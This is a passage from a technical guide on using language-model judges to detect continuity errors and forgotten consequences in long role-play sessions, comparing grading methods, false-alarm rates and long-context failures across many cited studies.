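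Stopping at the first conflict also causes problems when grading whole sessions. Ilse's session would end at the rope on turn 70, and nobody would learn how the narrator handled Harl, the debt, Tam or the widow. More than half of GPT-5.2's runs ended within 20 turns, while the shortest gap between cause and opportunity in Ilse's session is 51 turns. NCP-Bench therefore contains few tests of consequences from that far back.

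A run ends at its first conflict, so if a narrator ignores the player at turn 10, the run can't go on to have a fact conflict at turn 30. GPT-5.2's rate of fact conflicts may be low partly because 31 percent of its runs ended when it ignored the player. A session grader should log the error, leave the ledger entry unchanged, and continue to the end of the session.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

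A ledger makes it easy to check every turn against every entry, but doing so can produce many false alarms. If a session has 120 turns and a judge compares each one with 50 entries, it makes 6,000 checks. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in 1 percent of them, the grader gets 60 false alarms. Sending all 50 entries in one prompt per turn saves money, but the judge still has to make 6,000 comparisons and could get any of them wrong.

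Now suppose someone first picks out 300 pairs, each matching an entry with a passage where it should matter. At the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, the judge wrongly flags 3 pairs. If the session contains ten real contradictions and the judge finds eight with or without this selection, the results are as follows.

| Method | Checks | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
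| Every entry at every turn | 6,000 | 8 | 60 | 12% |
| Chosen opportunities | 300 | 8 | 3 | 73% |

The judge is equally accurate in both rows, with a specificity of 99 percent, but a person using the first method would still have to discard seven or eight false findings for every real one.

The figure of 6,000 is somewhat too high, because a judge would not check an entry before its event has happened. In Ilse's session, E1 can be checked at 112 later turns and E6 at 70. The six entries together allow 554 checks. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, that means five or six false alarms in a session with a single reversal. Checking only the six chosen passages would produce an average of 0.06 false alarms.

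If the judge checks only selected opportunities, it will miss contradictions in the other passages. Its error rate may also be higher on the selected passages, because they are harder to judge. A conversation about the harvest clearly doesn't contradict a lost hand, but it is harder to decide whether a one-handed woman could have rowed a boat. If the judge were wrong as often as in Wan and Chen's control pairs, where it reported the targeted contradiction 25 percent of the time, 300 checks would produce 75 false alarms. Their test used a different procedure, so this is only a warning about difficult cases.

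NCP-Bench gives a more hopeful figure. If the four disputed findings came from the main runs, the judge raised about four false alarms in 2,500 turns, or one in every 600, even though it compared each turn with the whole ledger. At that rate, only about one in five 120-turn sessions would have a false alarm. But nobody measured how many real errors the judge missed, and the experts may have found it easier to accept its verdicts than to dispute them. Anyone planning to use a judge should estimate its false-alarm and miss rates on sessions like the ones it will grade.

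### What the judge should write down

The judge should answer in a format that makes bad findings easy to reject. The judge in NCP-Bench gives the number of the fact or commitment it flags as violated, with a short reason. ConStory-Checker requires quotations and their locations but has no ledger to refer to. A session judge can combine the two formats and add fields that both lack. The form below is an untested proposal, filled in for the rope example.

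| Field | What the judge writes | Answer for turn 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The entry's number and original quotation | E1: "The chain took her left hand off at the wrist." |
| Quotation | The exact words that may contradict it, with the turn and speaker | Turn 70, narrator: "Ilse climbed the rope hand over hand." |
| Cause given | The words that explain the change, or "none" | None |
| Verdict | One choice from a fixed list | Reversal |
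| Uncertainty | The best reason to doubt the verdict, and whether a person should check it | "Hand over hand" might be a loose phrase for climbing. No check needed. |

A program can check the first two fields without understanding the story. It looks up the entry, searches the transcript for the quotation, and rejects the finding if the quotation is missing. ConStory-Checker requires a conflicting quotation only "if applicable", because some of its error types, such as abandoned plot elements, have no second passage. A reversal always has a second passage, so the quotation should be mandatory here. Naming the speaker helps with cases like Halvor's bluff.

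The judge fills in the cause before the verdict because a language model writes its answer in order, and if it has already written "reversal", it may then generate reasons to support that verdict. To fill in the cause, the judge needs the passage, the entry and its dated notes, the world's rules from the top of the ledger, and the narration just before the passage, where a healer might have appeared.

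The verdict list should include "no contradiction", "explained change" and "unresolved" as well as "reversal". ConStory-Checker prompts the judge to extract sentences that contain a given kind of error, which suggests that such errors exist. A neutral question, such as "What does this passage imply about E1?", gives the judge less reason to invent an error. The walk through Harl's gate is an omission, so the right verdict in this check is "no contradiction".

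When the judge is uncertain, it should give a reason rather than a percentage, because a person can check a reason. In the speaker identification test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75 percent for a line that was Ron's. The judge might write, for example, that the stranger who told Ilse to keep both hands on the table may not have seen her stump. A reader can check this against the scene, and if the text doesn't settle it, the verdict should be "unresolved".

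Small changes to a prompt can help one judge and harm another. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, adding two worked examples raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 55 to 60 percent but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 76 to 58 percent, because Claude began to flag almost everything. Asking for written reasoning first helped GPT-4o and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly worse. The designer of a session judge should therefore test each version of the prompt on the model that will use it, and retest it when switching models.

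## Finding consequences that the narration leaves out

The narration at Harl's gate leaves out the ban, so a judge has no second passage to quote as contradicting it. Most turns that don't mention the ban are sound. The judge therefore has to determine where the ban should have appeared before it can detect the omission.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same difficulty with answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. When language models reviewed keys with planted mistakes, they found wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page and challenge it, but has to work out the right answers again to find a missing one. With false alarms on correct keys subtracted, detection was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones, and the confidence interval for the second figure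 included zero.

### AbsenceBench

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) made the task about as easy as it can be in *AbsenceBench*. They took poems, number sequences and code changes, deleted about a tenth of the lines, and gave each model both the original and the shortened version. In the poetry prompt, a student recites a poem from memory and the model has to list the lines the student missed. The test has 4,302 items, averaging 5,000 tokens. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

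| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short program could solve every item by comparing the two versions line by line. The models also did far better at finding inserted lines than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, the three models they tried scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

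The researchers suspect the problem lies in the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on any part of its input while it writes, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. The average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude-3.7-Sonnet, this time without reasoning, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama-4-Maverick. Markers can't help a session judge directly, since anyone who could place them would already have found the omissions, but the result suggests giving the judge something definite to look for.

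Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers think that a long deleted stretch is easier to reproduce than scattered single lines. Part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 60 percent of the missing lines and always lists five lines that aren't missing. Its F1 is 71 with 50 lines missing and 46 with 5 missing, although it finds the same share of them. Either explanation suggests that models would do poorly on a role-play session, where a few omissions are spread over thousands of sentences.

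AbsenceBench covers only literal deletions and reports no error bars. All 14 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists the same number of models and the same top-scoring ones.

### Newer evidence from medical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to session grading, because its omissions concern meaning and the judge has no complete note to compare with the one it is checking. The study used the kind of notes that AI programs draft from recorded medical consultations. The researchers removed one fact from a complete note, such as a patient's allergy to an antibiotic, and asked a judge to check the note against the transcript. In other notes they added or altered a fact instead.

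All eight versions of the judge used one GPT-family model without extended reasoning. Each version graded the flawed note and its intact twin separately, so guessing would rank the flawed note lower half the time. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges graded the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63 percent. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimization didn't produce a usable detector for omissions under these settings.

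Changing the task worked better. One method has a model list the facts in the transcript and grade their importance, then checks whether each fact is in the note and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. Another puts the listing and checking into a single prompt and lets the model reason at length.

| Method | Flawed notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score (best of the eight with few false alarms) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
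| One question per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. In a separate comparison, a judge that received a list of facts but gave one overall score ordered 63 percent of the pairs correctly, up from 57 percent. A judge that marked each fact as present or absent ordered 79 percent correctly.

In the same study, flagging a note for any absent fact of at least supporting importance raised detection to 59.0 percent, but it also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete notes, because sound notes often leave such facts out. Stories leave out far more, so a judge that expected every scene to include every open ledger entry would flag nearly every scene.

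Even the best method missed more than 60 percent of the flawed notes. A session judge has some advantages, since the ledger already lists the facts and each passage is short. But a story can show that a ban still holds through a guard's hesitation, which is harder to recognize than the explicit mention of an allergy that a doctor's note should contain. We therefore can't apply these detection rates to role-play.

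### The opportunity search

The medical results support checking one entry against one passage at a time. The search has four steps.

1. From each entry, derive the situations it should affect.
2. Find the passages where those situations occur.
3. Ask one narrow question about each passage.
4. Accept "yes" only with a quotation.

The keeper has already done most of the first step by filling in the entry's last field. *T-Mem* (2026), a memory system for conversational models, similarly stores each memory with the future cues that should bring it back, because a search for similar wording would miss some of those cues.

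For the second step, asking the judge to list every turn where E5 should matter is risky, because models are better at judging candidates than at producing complete lists. In the answer-key study, Chen and colleagues gave models short lists of words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter". Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when the model judged one word at a time, and from 0.26 to 0.48 when it had to write out all the matching words. Extended reasoning closed a similar gap for GPT-5.1, but whether a scene should reflect a ban is much less clear-cut than whether a word has a double letter.

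It is therefore safer to go through the turns one by one and ask, "Does Ilse meet anyone here who would enforce Harl's ban?" The judge should lean toward "yes" at this stage, because a passage wrongly marked "no" will never be checked, whereas a wrong "yes" only adds a passage to check.

#### E5 at turn 92

The ban should matter when Ilse comes to one of Harl's gates, meets the watch or the magistrate, or needs official permission in the town. Suppose the narration mentions Harl in three turns after the ban. Two merchants discuss its wool prices at turn 63, Ilse passes a signpost to Harl at turn 91, and she walks through the gate at turn 92. Only turn 92 is an opportunity for the narration to honor the ban, because Ilse is at a gate.

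The passage should include the rest of the banned character's visit, because a guard might catch up with her a turn later. The judge then answers the question "Does the gate guard react to the ban?" Nobody in the narration remarks on her, so the judge has nothing to quote and answers "no".

A single question can be too narrow, though. If Ilse had hidden under a hay cart to get in, the ban would have shaped the scene without any guard reacting. The judge needs a second question about whether Ilse does anything to avoid recognition, and a "yes" to either question counts as honoring the ban.

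The quotation also has to depend on the consequence. "The guard glanced up and reached for his whistle" supports a "yes", but "The guard glanced up as she passed" doesn't, because it would fit any visitor. The wording of the question matters too, because a judge asked whether the ban appears could truthfully answer "yes" if the passage began "Harl, which had banned her, lay ahead", even if the guards then waved her in. Fox and colleagues found a related weakness in both of their better methods. When a second mention of the removed fact remained elsewhere in the note, the single prompt caught 4 of 57 omissions and the method with one question per fact caught none.

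#### E4 at turn 101

The debt creates a different kind of opportunity because it depends on the date. Day 30 can arrive without a moneylender appearing or Ilse buying anything. A program that searches the transcript for "debt", "lender" or "crowns" will find nothing at turn 101, because the narrator left the debt out. It would have found the passage if Ilse had worried about the money. The search therefore favors passages in which the narrator remembered the debt, so the score could look perfect despite the omission.

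A search by similar meaning has the same weakness when the later scene has nothing in common with the original event. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of memory in conversation, is built around cases where the model has to apply an earlier constraint in a later situation that doesn't resemble it.

The grader needs a calendar that gives the story day of every turn. A program can then compare the calendar with the dates in the ledger and select the turns from the start of day 30 through turn 101.

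| | E5, ban from Harl | E4, debt |
|---|---|---|
| What creates the opportunity | Ilse meets people who enforce the ban | Day 30 arrives |
| How to find it | Check each turn for such a meeting | Compare the calendar with the due date |
| Passage | Turn 92 and the rest of the visit | Start of day 30 through turn 101 |
| Question | Does the gate guard react to the ban? | Does anyone act, speak or worry because of the debt? |
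| Quotation for "yes" | None | None |
| Verdict | Omission | Omission |

The date counts as one opportunity. If every later turn also counted, the nineteen turns after turn 101 would add nineteen omissions for one forgotten payment. The next opportunity for E4 comes when Ilse handles a large sum or meets the lender.

A "no" alone doesn't show whether the narration failed, since the passage might contradict the consequence or explain why it has ended. The quotation rule also makes "no" the default, so a judge will sometimes miss a consequence that the narration honors subtly. A person should review the negative answers first.

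### Comparing the passage with a rewritten one

A comparison offers another way to give the judge something definite. A model, preferably not the judge, rewrites the passage so that it honors the entry with as few changes as possible. The judge then reads both versions, without knowing which is the original, and says which fits the ledger better or whether they fit equally well. For turn 92 the two versions might be:

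- "Ilse walked in through the main gate, and the noise of the market closed around her."
- "Ilse pulled her hood low and walked in through the main gate, and the noise of the market closed around her."

The rewrite puts a visible detail where the original has a gap, much as the markers did in AbsenceBench. But it also biases the comparison, because a version that refers to the ledger will often seem to fit it better even if the original was fine. The grader should run the same comparison on passages that already honor an entry, such as the widow's refusal at turn 118. If the judge prefers the rewrite there too, its preference at turn 92 is weak evidence of an omission. Repeating each comparison with the order swapped will show whether the judge favors a version because of its position.

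The rewriting is useful even without the judge's choice, because if nobody can mention the ban naturally in a conversation about the harvest, that conversation probably wasn't an opportunity to bring it up.

### Forcing an opportunity

Some sessions never test a consequence. If Ilse stays away from Harl for the rest of the story, nobody learns whether the narrator would have honored the ban. A tester can play a scene that makes the consequence matter, but the player's words can remind the narrator of it.

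| What the tester writes | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| "I walk up to the guards who banned me." | The whole consequence |
| "I walk to the main gate of Harl." | The town's name |
| "I follow the road to the nearest market town." | Almost nothing, if that town is Harl |

Even the town's name can be a strong reminder, especially in a system such as *CriticaLLM* that retrieves events by location. The third version hints the least, but the narrator may invent another town. A debt is easier to test because the tester can let time pass without hinting at the debt. The tester writes, "I stay at the inn and rest for four weeks", and if the narrator agrees, the due date passes.

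A test scene also affects what comes after it. Once the guards have turned Ilse away, the ban is back in the recent turns, and the narrator is more likely to honor it later. So the tester should copy the transcript and any stored memory, play the scene on the copy, and leave the original session alone. The tester can also run the scene several times from the same point, since the narrator may reply differently each time. Ten runs show whether the guards react always, sometimes or never. The report should keep these results separate from the opportunities that arose in ordinary play, where the narrator may have had no reminder of the ban.

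### Forgetting and ignoring

The narrator may have omitted the ban at turn 92 because the ban was no longer in its context or memory, or it may have had the information and still left it out. A developer would fix the first problem by improving the memory and the second by changing the prompt or the model.

A direct question helps to tell them apart. The tester copies the session as it stood just before turn 92 and asks, outside the fiction, "Which towns, if any, have banned Ilse?" This is better than "Is Ilse banned from Harl?", which suggests its own answer. Using a copy keeps the question and answer out of the story's history.

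| | Narration honors the ban | Narration omits the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator names Harl | Available and used | Probably ignored |
| Narrator can't name it | Luck, or a reminder in the scene | Probably forgotten |

The right-hand column includes "probably" because some systems search their stored memory using the player's latest message. A question about bans would retrieve the ban, but "I walk through the gate" might not. So the narrator could answer the question correctly even if the ban was missing from its prompt at turn 92. If the system saves its prompts, the tester can read the one for that turn.

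Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, built a test called LIFESTATE-BENCH from such questions. It uses *Hamlet*, with the names changed, and a script that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the purpose. After each episode, a model playing one of the characters answers three kinds of questions:

- **Identity**, such as "Who are you?"
- **Past events**, such as whether Claudius and Gertrude agreed to let Hamlet leave.
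- **Relationships**, such as what Claudius is to Hamlet. After the first episode he is an uncle and stepfather. After the second he is also the murderer of Hamlet's father.

A DeepSeek model compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 1 to 100. These are the average scores when the model had the full text of all earlier episodes in its prompt.

| Script and model | Identity | Past events | Relationships |
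|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamlet*, Llama3.1-8B | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 |
| *Hamlet*, GPT-4-turbo | 84.3 | 62.3 | 54.2 |
| *Hamlet*, DeepSeek-R1 | 86.4 | 63.3 | 58.7 |
| New script, Llama3.1-8B | 83.6 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| New script, GPT-4-turbo | 85.4 | 75.5 | 62.9 |
| New script, DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 67.4 |

Relationships were the hardest for every model, and Llama3.1-8B's scores generally fell as the story went on. Replacing the full text with summaries changed the relationship scores by less than five points, and in two of six cases the summaries did slightly better, so the averages barely support the researchers' claim that summaries handle relationships poorly. The test is also small, with 311 questions, and its models are old.

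The relationship questions would suit E6. If the tester asks what Ilse is to Tam, the answer "his companion" is true but leaves out the betrayal, so the reference answer has to include the distrust.

A narrator can also answer correctly without relying on the session. When Fan and colleagues restored the original names in *Hamlet*, a model could answer correctly without any of the text. An invented story avoids that problem, but a narrator might still guess that a known arsonist is unwelcome in the town she burned. The tester can add questions about events that never happened, such as who pardoned Ilse, to see whether the narrator makes up answers.

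Even a correct answer drawn from the session shows only that the narrator can produce the fact when asked. At the gate, the narrator has to connect a woman walking into a town with a sentence from 51 turns earlier, without being prompted, and let that change what the guards do. In Chao and colleagues' memory test, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified an outdated statement when asked about it directly, but it gave wrong answers to most questions that assumed the statement was still true. Turn 92 therefore still counts as an omission, even if the narrator would have named Harl if asked a moment earlier.

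## Why judges become unreliable on very long transcripts

The checks described so far take many small steps, and it is tempting to replace them with one large one by giving the judge the whole transcript and asking for every error. Ilse's session comes to roughly 80,000 tokens, and many current models accept more than that. They may still grade it badly, for four different reasons:

- The transcript may not fit in the judge's context window.
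- The judge may overlook the relevant passage among all the others.
- Verdicts the judge has already given may sway the next one.
- The rubric may have no category for an error that spans many turns.

Only the first two depend on how much text the judge reads at once. The other two can also spoil the grading of a short conversation, so shortening the input won't fix them.

### Transcripts that don't fit

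When a transcript is too long for the judge's context window, the software either rejects it or cuts off part of the input. Counting rejections as wrong answers makes the results easy to misread.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared general language models with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. In one test, the judge read 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of context and chose the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the judges on 216 items.

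| Judge | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

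The scores in the last row fall because d1-ultra has a window of 32,000 tokens and got no credit for items that didn't fit. Its scores of 19.5 and 0 percent are far below guessing, which suggests that answers were missing rather than wrong. Across all lengths, it was right on 73.8 percent of the items it answered.

Silent cutting is more dangerous because the judge still returns a verdict on every passage. Suppose the software drops the oldest turns to fit Ilse's 80,000 tokens into a window of 64,000. The first 24 turns disappear, and with them the lost hand, the sprain and Oren's death. The judge could still notice that nobody at Harl's gate mentions the ban, since the ban dates from turn 41, but it would have no reason to object to the rope. It would miss every error whose cause lies in the missing turns and find some of those with later causes. The grader can detect the cut by logging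 how many tokens the judge received.

### Passages that the judge overlooks

Even when the whole transcript fits in the judge's context window, accuracy may still decline gradually as the transcript grows. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78 percent at 4,000 tokens to 59 percent at 8,000, well within its limit of about 65,000. GPT-5.6 shows no such decline. The 64K column has only nine items, so one answer changes a score by 11 points, and each column uses different items, so some columns may be harder. But the two models differ enough to show that the effect of length depends heavily on the judge.

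*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is a larger study of how well models answer questions about long documents, a task related to judging but not the same. A program filled a database with invented facts, wrote documents from it, and checked the models' answers against it, so the study needed no human graders or judges. Of the 26 open-weight models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse at the longer length. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, scored poorly at both lengths, rising from 24.8 to 28.6 percent. The median drop was 10.4 percentage points. The eleven models also tested at 200,000 tokens scored an average of 23.9 points lower there than at 32,000.

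| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

GLM 4.6 accepts 200,000 tokens, but its score at 128,000 does little to predict its decline at 200,000. A grader therefore can't rely on the advertised window or on a test at half the length of the real sessions.

In this study, scores fell most on questions that required facts from several documents. As the collection grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B lost 11 points on questions about a single document and 32 points on questions that combined several. Part of this gap may arise because a larger collection has more documents to combine. Still, the gap matters for the design of a session judge, because "List every error in this session" is the harder kind of question, while "Does this passage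 contradict E1?" is closer to the easier kind.

Second, models invented more answers as the text grew. Roig included questions about people and things that appeared nowhere in the documents. GLM 4.6 made up an answer to 7 percent of them at 32,000 tokens and to 72 percent at 200,000. A judge with this fault might report that a guard at Harl's gate recognized Ilse when no guard did. The quotation check described earlier protects against this at any length.

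Long texts don't always make judging harder, however. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, built LongJudgeBench from six sets of long texts, averaging about 9,250 tokens, that experts had already assessed. They split each set into four equal groups by length and measured how often four strong judges agreed with the experts.

| Type of text | Average tokens | Agreement as length increases |
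|---|---|---|
| Research reports, original layout | 10,131 | Falls |
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Falls |
| Reasoning that leads to a final answer | 3,053 | Falls |
| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | No decline; rises for some judges |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |

Agreement fell on some of the shortest texts but not on some much longer ones, so token count can't be the whole explanation. A chain of reasoning may be long because the problem was hard, in which case the judge would struggle with the problem rather than the length. Judges of the creative writing set decided which of two pieces was better written, which doesn't require remembering earlier events such as a character losing a hand, so the set is less like role-play grading than it might seem.

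Chen and colleagues describe a more relevant failure. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. The judge gave it 9.26 points and the human grader gave it 5.87. The judge seems to have rewarded the amount of related material. A long session full of honored consequences could similarly earn a good overall grade even if the narration left out the most important one.

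### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A grader can save tokens by having the judge assess one passage after another in a single conversation. By the sixth passage, the judge's input also contains its five earlier verdicts.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether such a history matters. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test questions appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 others that already had answers. The answers in these histories were 90 percent "yes", 90 percent "no", or evenly split. Each model answered ten times under each condition, for a total of 84,088 calls.

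Adding a history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3 percent of the comparisons. The average probability of an answer moved by 11 percentage points after mostly negative histories, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly positive ones. The effect was about twice as large on questions the model had answered inconsistently without a history. In Ilse's session, the verdict on Tam's joke would be most at risk, since it is the least certain of the six.

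The direction in which the answers moved is less clear. Temkit concludes that a history mostly pushes models toward "no". But under the paper's own formula, the same figures show a push toward "yes", and in a follow-up with two small models, every history tested made "yes" more likely. For session grading, this suggests that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but it doesn't establish whether they make a judge stricter or more lenient.

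In the main experiment, fifty earlier answers had about the same effect as five, so splitting a session into batches of ten passages would not help much. This also means the problem doesn't grow steadily with the transcript. It appears in long sessions because they have more passages to grade. In the follow-up, however, one of the two small models did keep shifting as the number of earlier answers increased from 5 to 50.

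To check whether earlier verdicts influence later ones, the grader can have the judge assess the same passages in a different order. If the verdict on a passage changes, earlier verdicts may be the reason. Verdicts can also vary between runs, so the grader should repeat the original order a few times for comparison.

### Rubrics with no place for the error

The fourth problem can look exactly like poor memory. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent their company built to take orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, keeps a cart and places an order once the customer confirms it. A judge scores every conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and can add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate determines whether the conversation passes.

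Human reviewers read the transcripts to find what the gate had missed. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In another batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, though the gate had passed every conversation.

The gate does not use the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no response or breaks a fixed rule in the software, so these figures are not evidence that the judge lost track of the conversations.

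In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart. In 113 of those 114 cases, it marked the conversation down for brand voice. None of the 125 notes caused the gate to fail a conversation. These failures were mostly due to the rubric, which had no category for such problems, and to the system's setup, which kept the judge's scores from reaching the gate.

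It is unclear how well the judge detected defects. Zhang and colleagues argue that it often did detect them, but they sorted its notes by keyword and did not check whether each note described a real defect. Two people independently labeled a sample of 80 conversations, and one found defects in 15 (19 percent) while the other found them in 9 (11 percent). The judge had written notes on 57 percent of conversations. Some of those notes were probably false alarms, although people do miss defects.

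The conversations were also short, with 5 to 9 user turns. In one test case, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then says to confirm the order. The judge has to know which order the customer meant, which was settled three turns earlier. By comparison, the rope comes 62 turns after Ilse loses her hand. An evaluation can therefore miss errors that span turns long before the transcript becomes difficult to read.

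In a session report, this failure appears as a mismatch between comments and scores. A judge that can rate only prose, pacing and character voice might write "Didn't she lose a hand?" and take a point off for character voice. The verdicts used here already include reversal and omission, so a judge can record these errors directly, but each verdict still has to reach the final report. Zhang and colleagues also suggest showing the judge what changed between turns, such as the cart before and after, but they haven't tested this or any other remedy.

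### When more text helped

At least one study found that judges did better on longer conversations. In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) had six models read 2,817 conversations in which a user tries to get a harmful answer while hiding the real aim. The models had to state that aim in one sentence. Accuracy rose with conversation length for all six.

The longest quarter of these conversations began at only 4,000 characters, which is less than two turns of Ilse's session. The task also differs. A user who keeps pursuing the same aim reveals it a little more with each message, so longer conversations contain more evidence. But the sentence about Ilse's hand appears once, and most of what follows has nothing to do with it. The mixture of sources may have contributed too, because average accuracy ranged from 24 percent on one set of conversations to 81 percent on another, and the comparison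 by length pooled them. The result does rule out a general law that judges get worse with every added turn.

None of the six works in this section studied role-play. Their findings come from other tasks, most of which used much shorter inputs.

| Work | What the model did | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian | Chose between two responses | 4,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Roig | Answered questions about documents | 32,000 to 200,000 tokens |
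| Chen and colleagues | Assessed reports, stories and reasoning | 9,250 tokens on average |
| Temkit | Gave yes-or-no verdicts | Short items after up to 50 others |
| Zhang and colleagues | Checked orders for defects | 5 to 9 user turns |
| Kim and colleagues | Stated a user's hidden aim | Mostly under 4,000 characters |
| *Ilse's session, for comparison* | | *About 80,000 tokens, 120 turns* |

Scores in *Finding Flawed Fictions* dropped on longer fairy tales. This is the closest evidence from fiction, but those tales had no player and were far shorter than Ilse's session. The judge in NCP-Bench graded interactive stories, but only one turn at a time.

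### What a window leaves out

Dividing a long transcript into overlapping windows, the obvious remedy, fails when a cause and the later opportunity to honor it are too far apart. With windows of 20 turns, each starting 10 turns after the last, Ilse's session needs 11 windows. Any two passages up to 10 turns apart appear together in at least one of them. But the shortest gap between cause and opportunity in her session is 51 turns, so the judge would never see both in the same window for any of the four errors.

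| What the judge reads | What it can tell about the rope at turn 70 |
|---|---|
| Turns 61 to 80 | A woman climbs a rope. Nothing is wrong. |
| Turns 61 to 80, with E1 | She should have only one hand. This is a reversal unless an earlier turn explains it. |
| Turns 8 to 70 | The injury, the climb and any explanation are all there, if the judge connects them. |

In the first row, even a perfect judge fails, because without E1 it has no reason to doubt that the woman can climb a rope with both hands. A longer window could solve this, but it would need 63 turns, or about 42,000 tokens, to hold both turn 8 and turn 70, and at that length the judge may start to overlook things again. Adding E1 to the short window takes about 100 tokens.

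The second row still has a gap. Suppose a healer gave Ilse a new hand at turn 60 and the keeper failed to record it. Turn 70 falls into two windows, and only one of them includes turn 60. The judge would report an explained change from turns 51 to 70, which include the healer, and a reversal from turns 61 to 80, which don't. When verdicts conflict like this, the grader should check the evidence instead of taking a vote, because the verdict from the window with the explanation is right even if it is in the minority.

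### The other remedies and their costs

The table below estimates how much text the models would read to grade Ilse's session against her six entries. It assumes 667 tokens per turn, 100 per ledger entry and 3,000 for a summary, and leaves out the instructions and the judge's answers.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, all entries together | 1 | 81,000 |
| Whole transcript, one entry per call | 6 | 481,000 |
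| Overlapping windows with the ledger | 11 | 153,000 |
| Turn-by-turn search, then one call per passage | 126 | 173,000 |
| Summary with the ledger | 2 | 84,000 |

Checking **one ledger entry per call** gives the judge a narrower question than finding every error, and it keeps the verdict on the ban from influencing the verdict on the debt. But the judge still has to find the right passage among 80,000 tokens. Token use also grows with the ledger, and 50 entries would require about four million tokens.

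**Retrieving passages for each entry** removes most of the irrelevant text. Subramanian recommends selecting the relevant parts first when a small decision model judges a long input, although the paper doesn't test this. The estimate in the table uses the turn-by-turn search from the previous section. The judge then receives each marked passage with the turns around it, five turns in all. A keyword search would use much less compute, but it would miss omissions such as the forgotten debt, and the judge's verdicts wouldn't show that anything had been missed.

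Temkit's main recommendation is to use a fresh context for each verdict. This completely removes the influence of earlier verdicts, and the only added expense is resending the instructions. With 500-token instructions, the 126 calls in the table would add 63,000 tokens. If that is too expensive, Temkit suggests mixing questions with different expected answers in one conversation, but some influence will probably remain, because balanced histories also shifted the models' answers.

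**Summaries** shorten the input most, but they can remove details the judge needs. If the healer appears at turn 60 and the summary includes only "Ilse rested at a monastery", the judge will mistake an explained change for a reversal. A summary can also hide a real reversal, for example by including that Ilse "reached the top of the tower" but not how she climbed it. A summary can help a grader find the right part of a session, but the judge should base its verdict on the original text.

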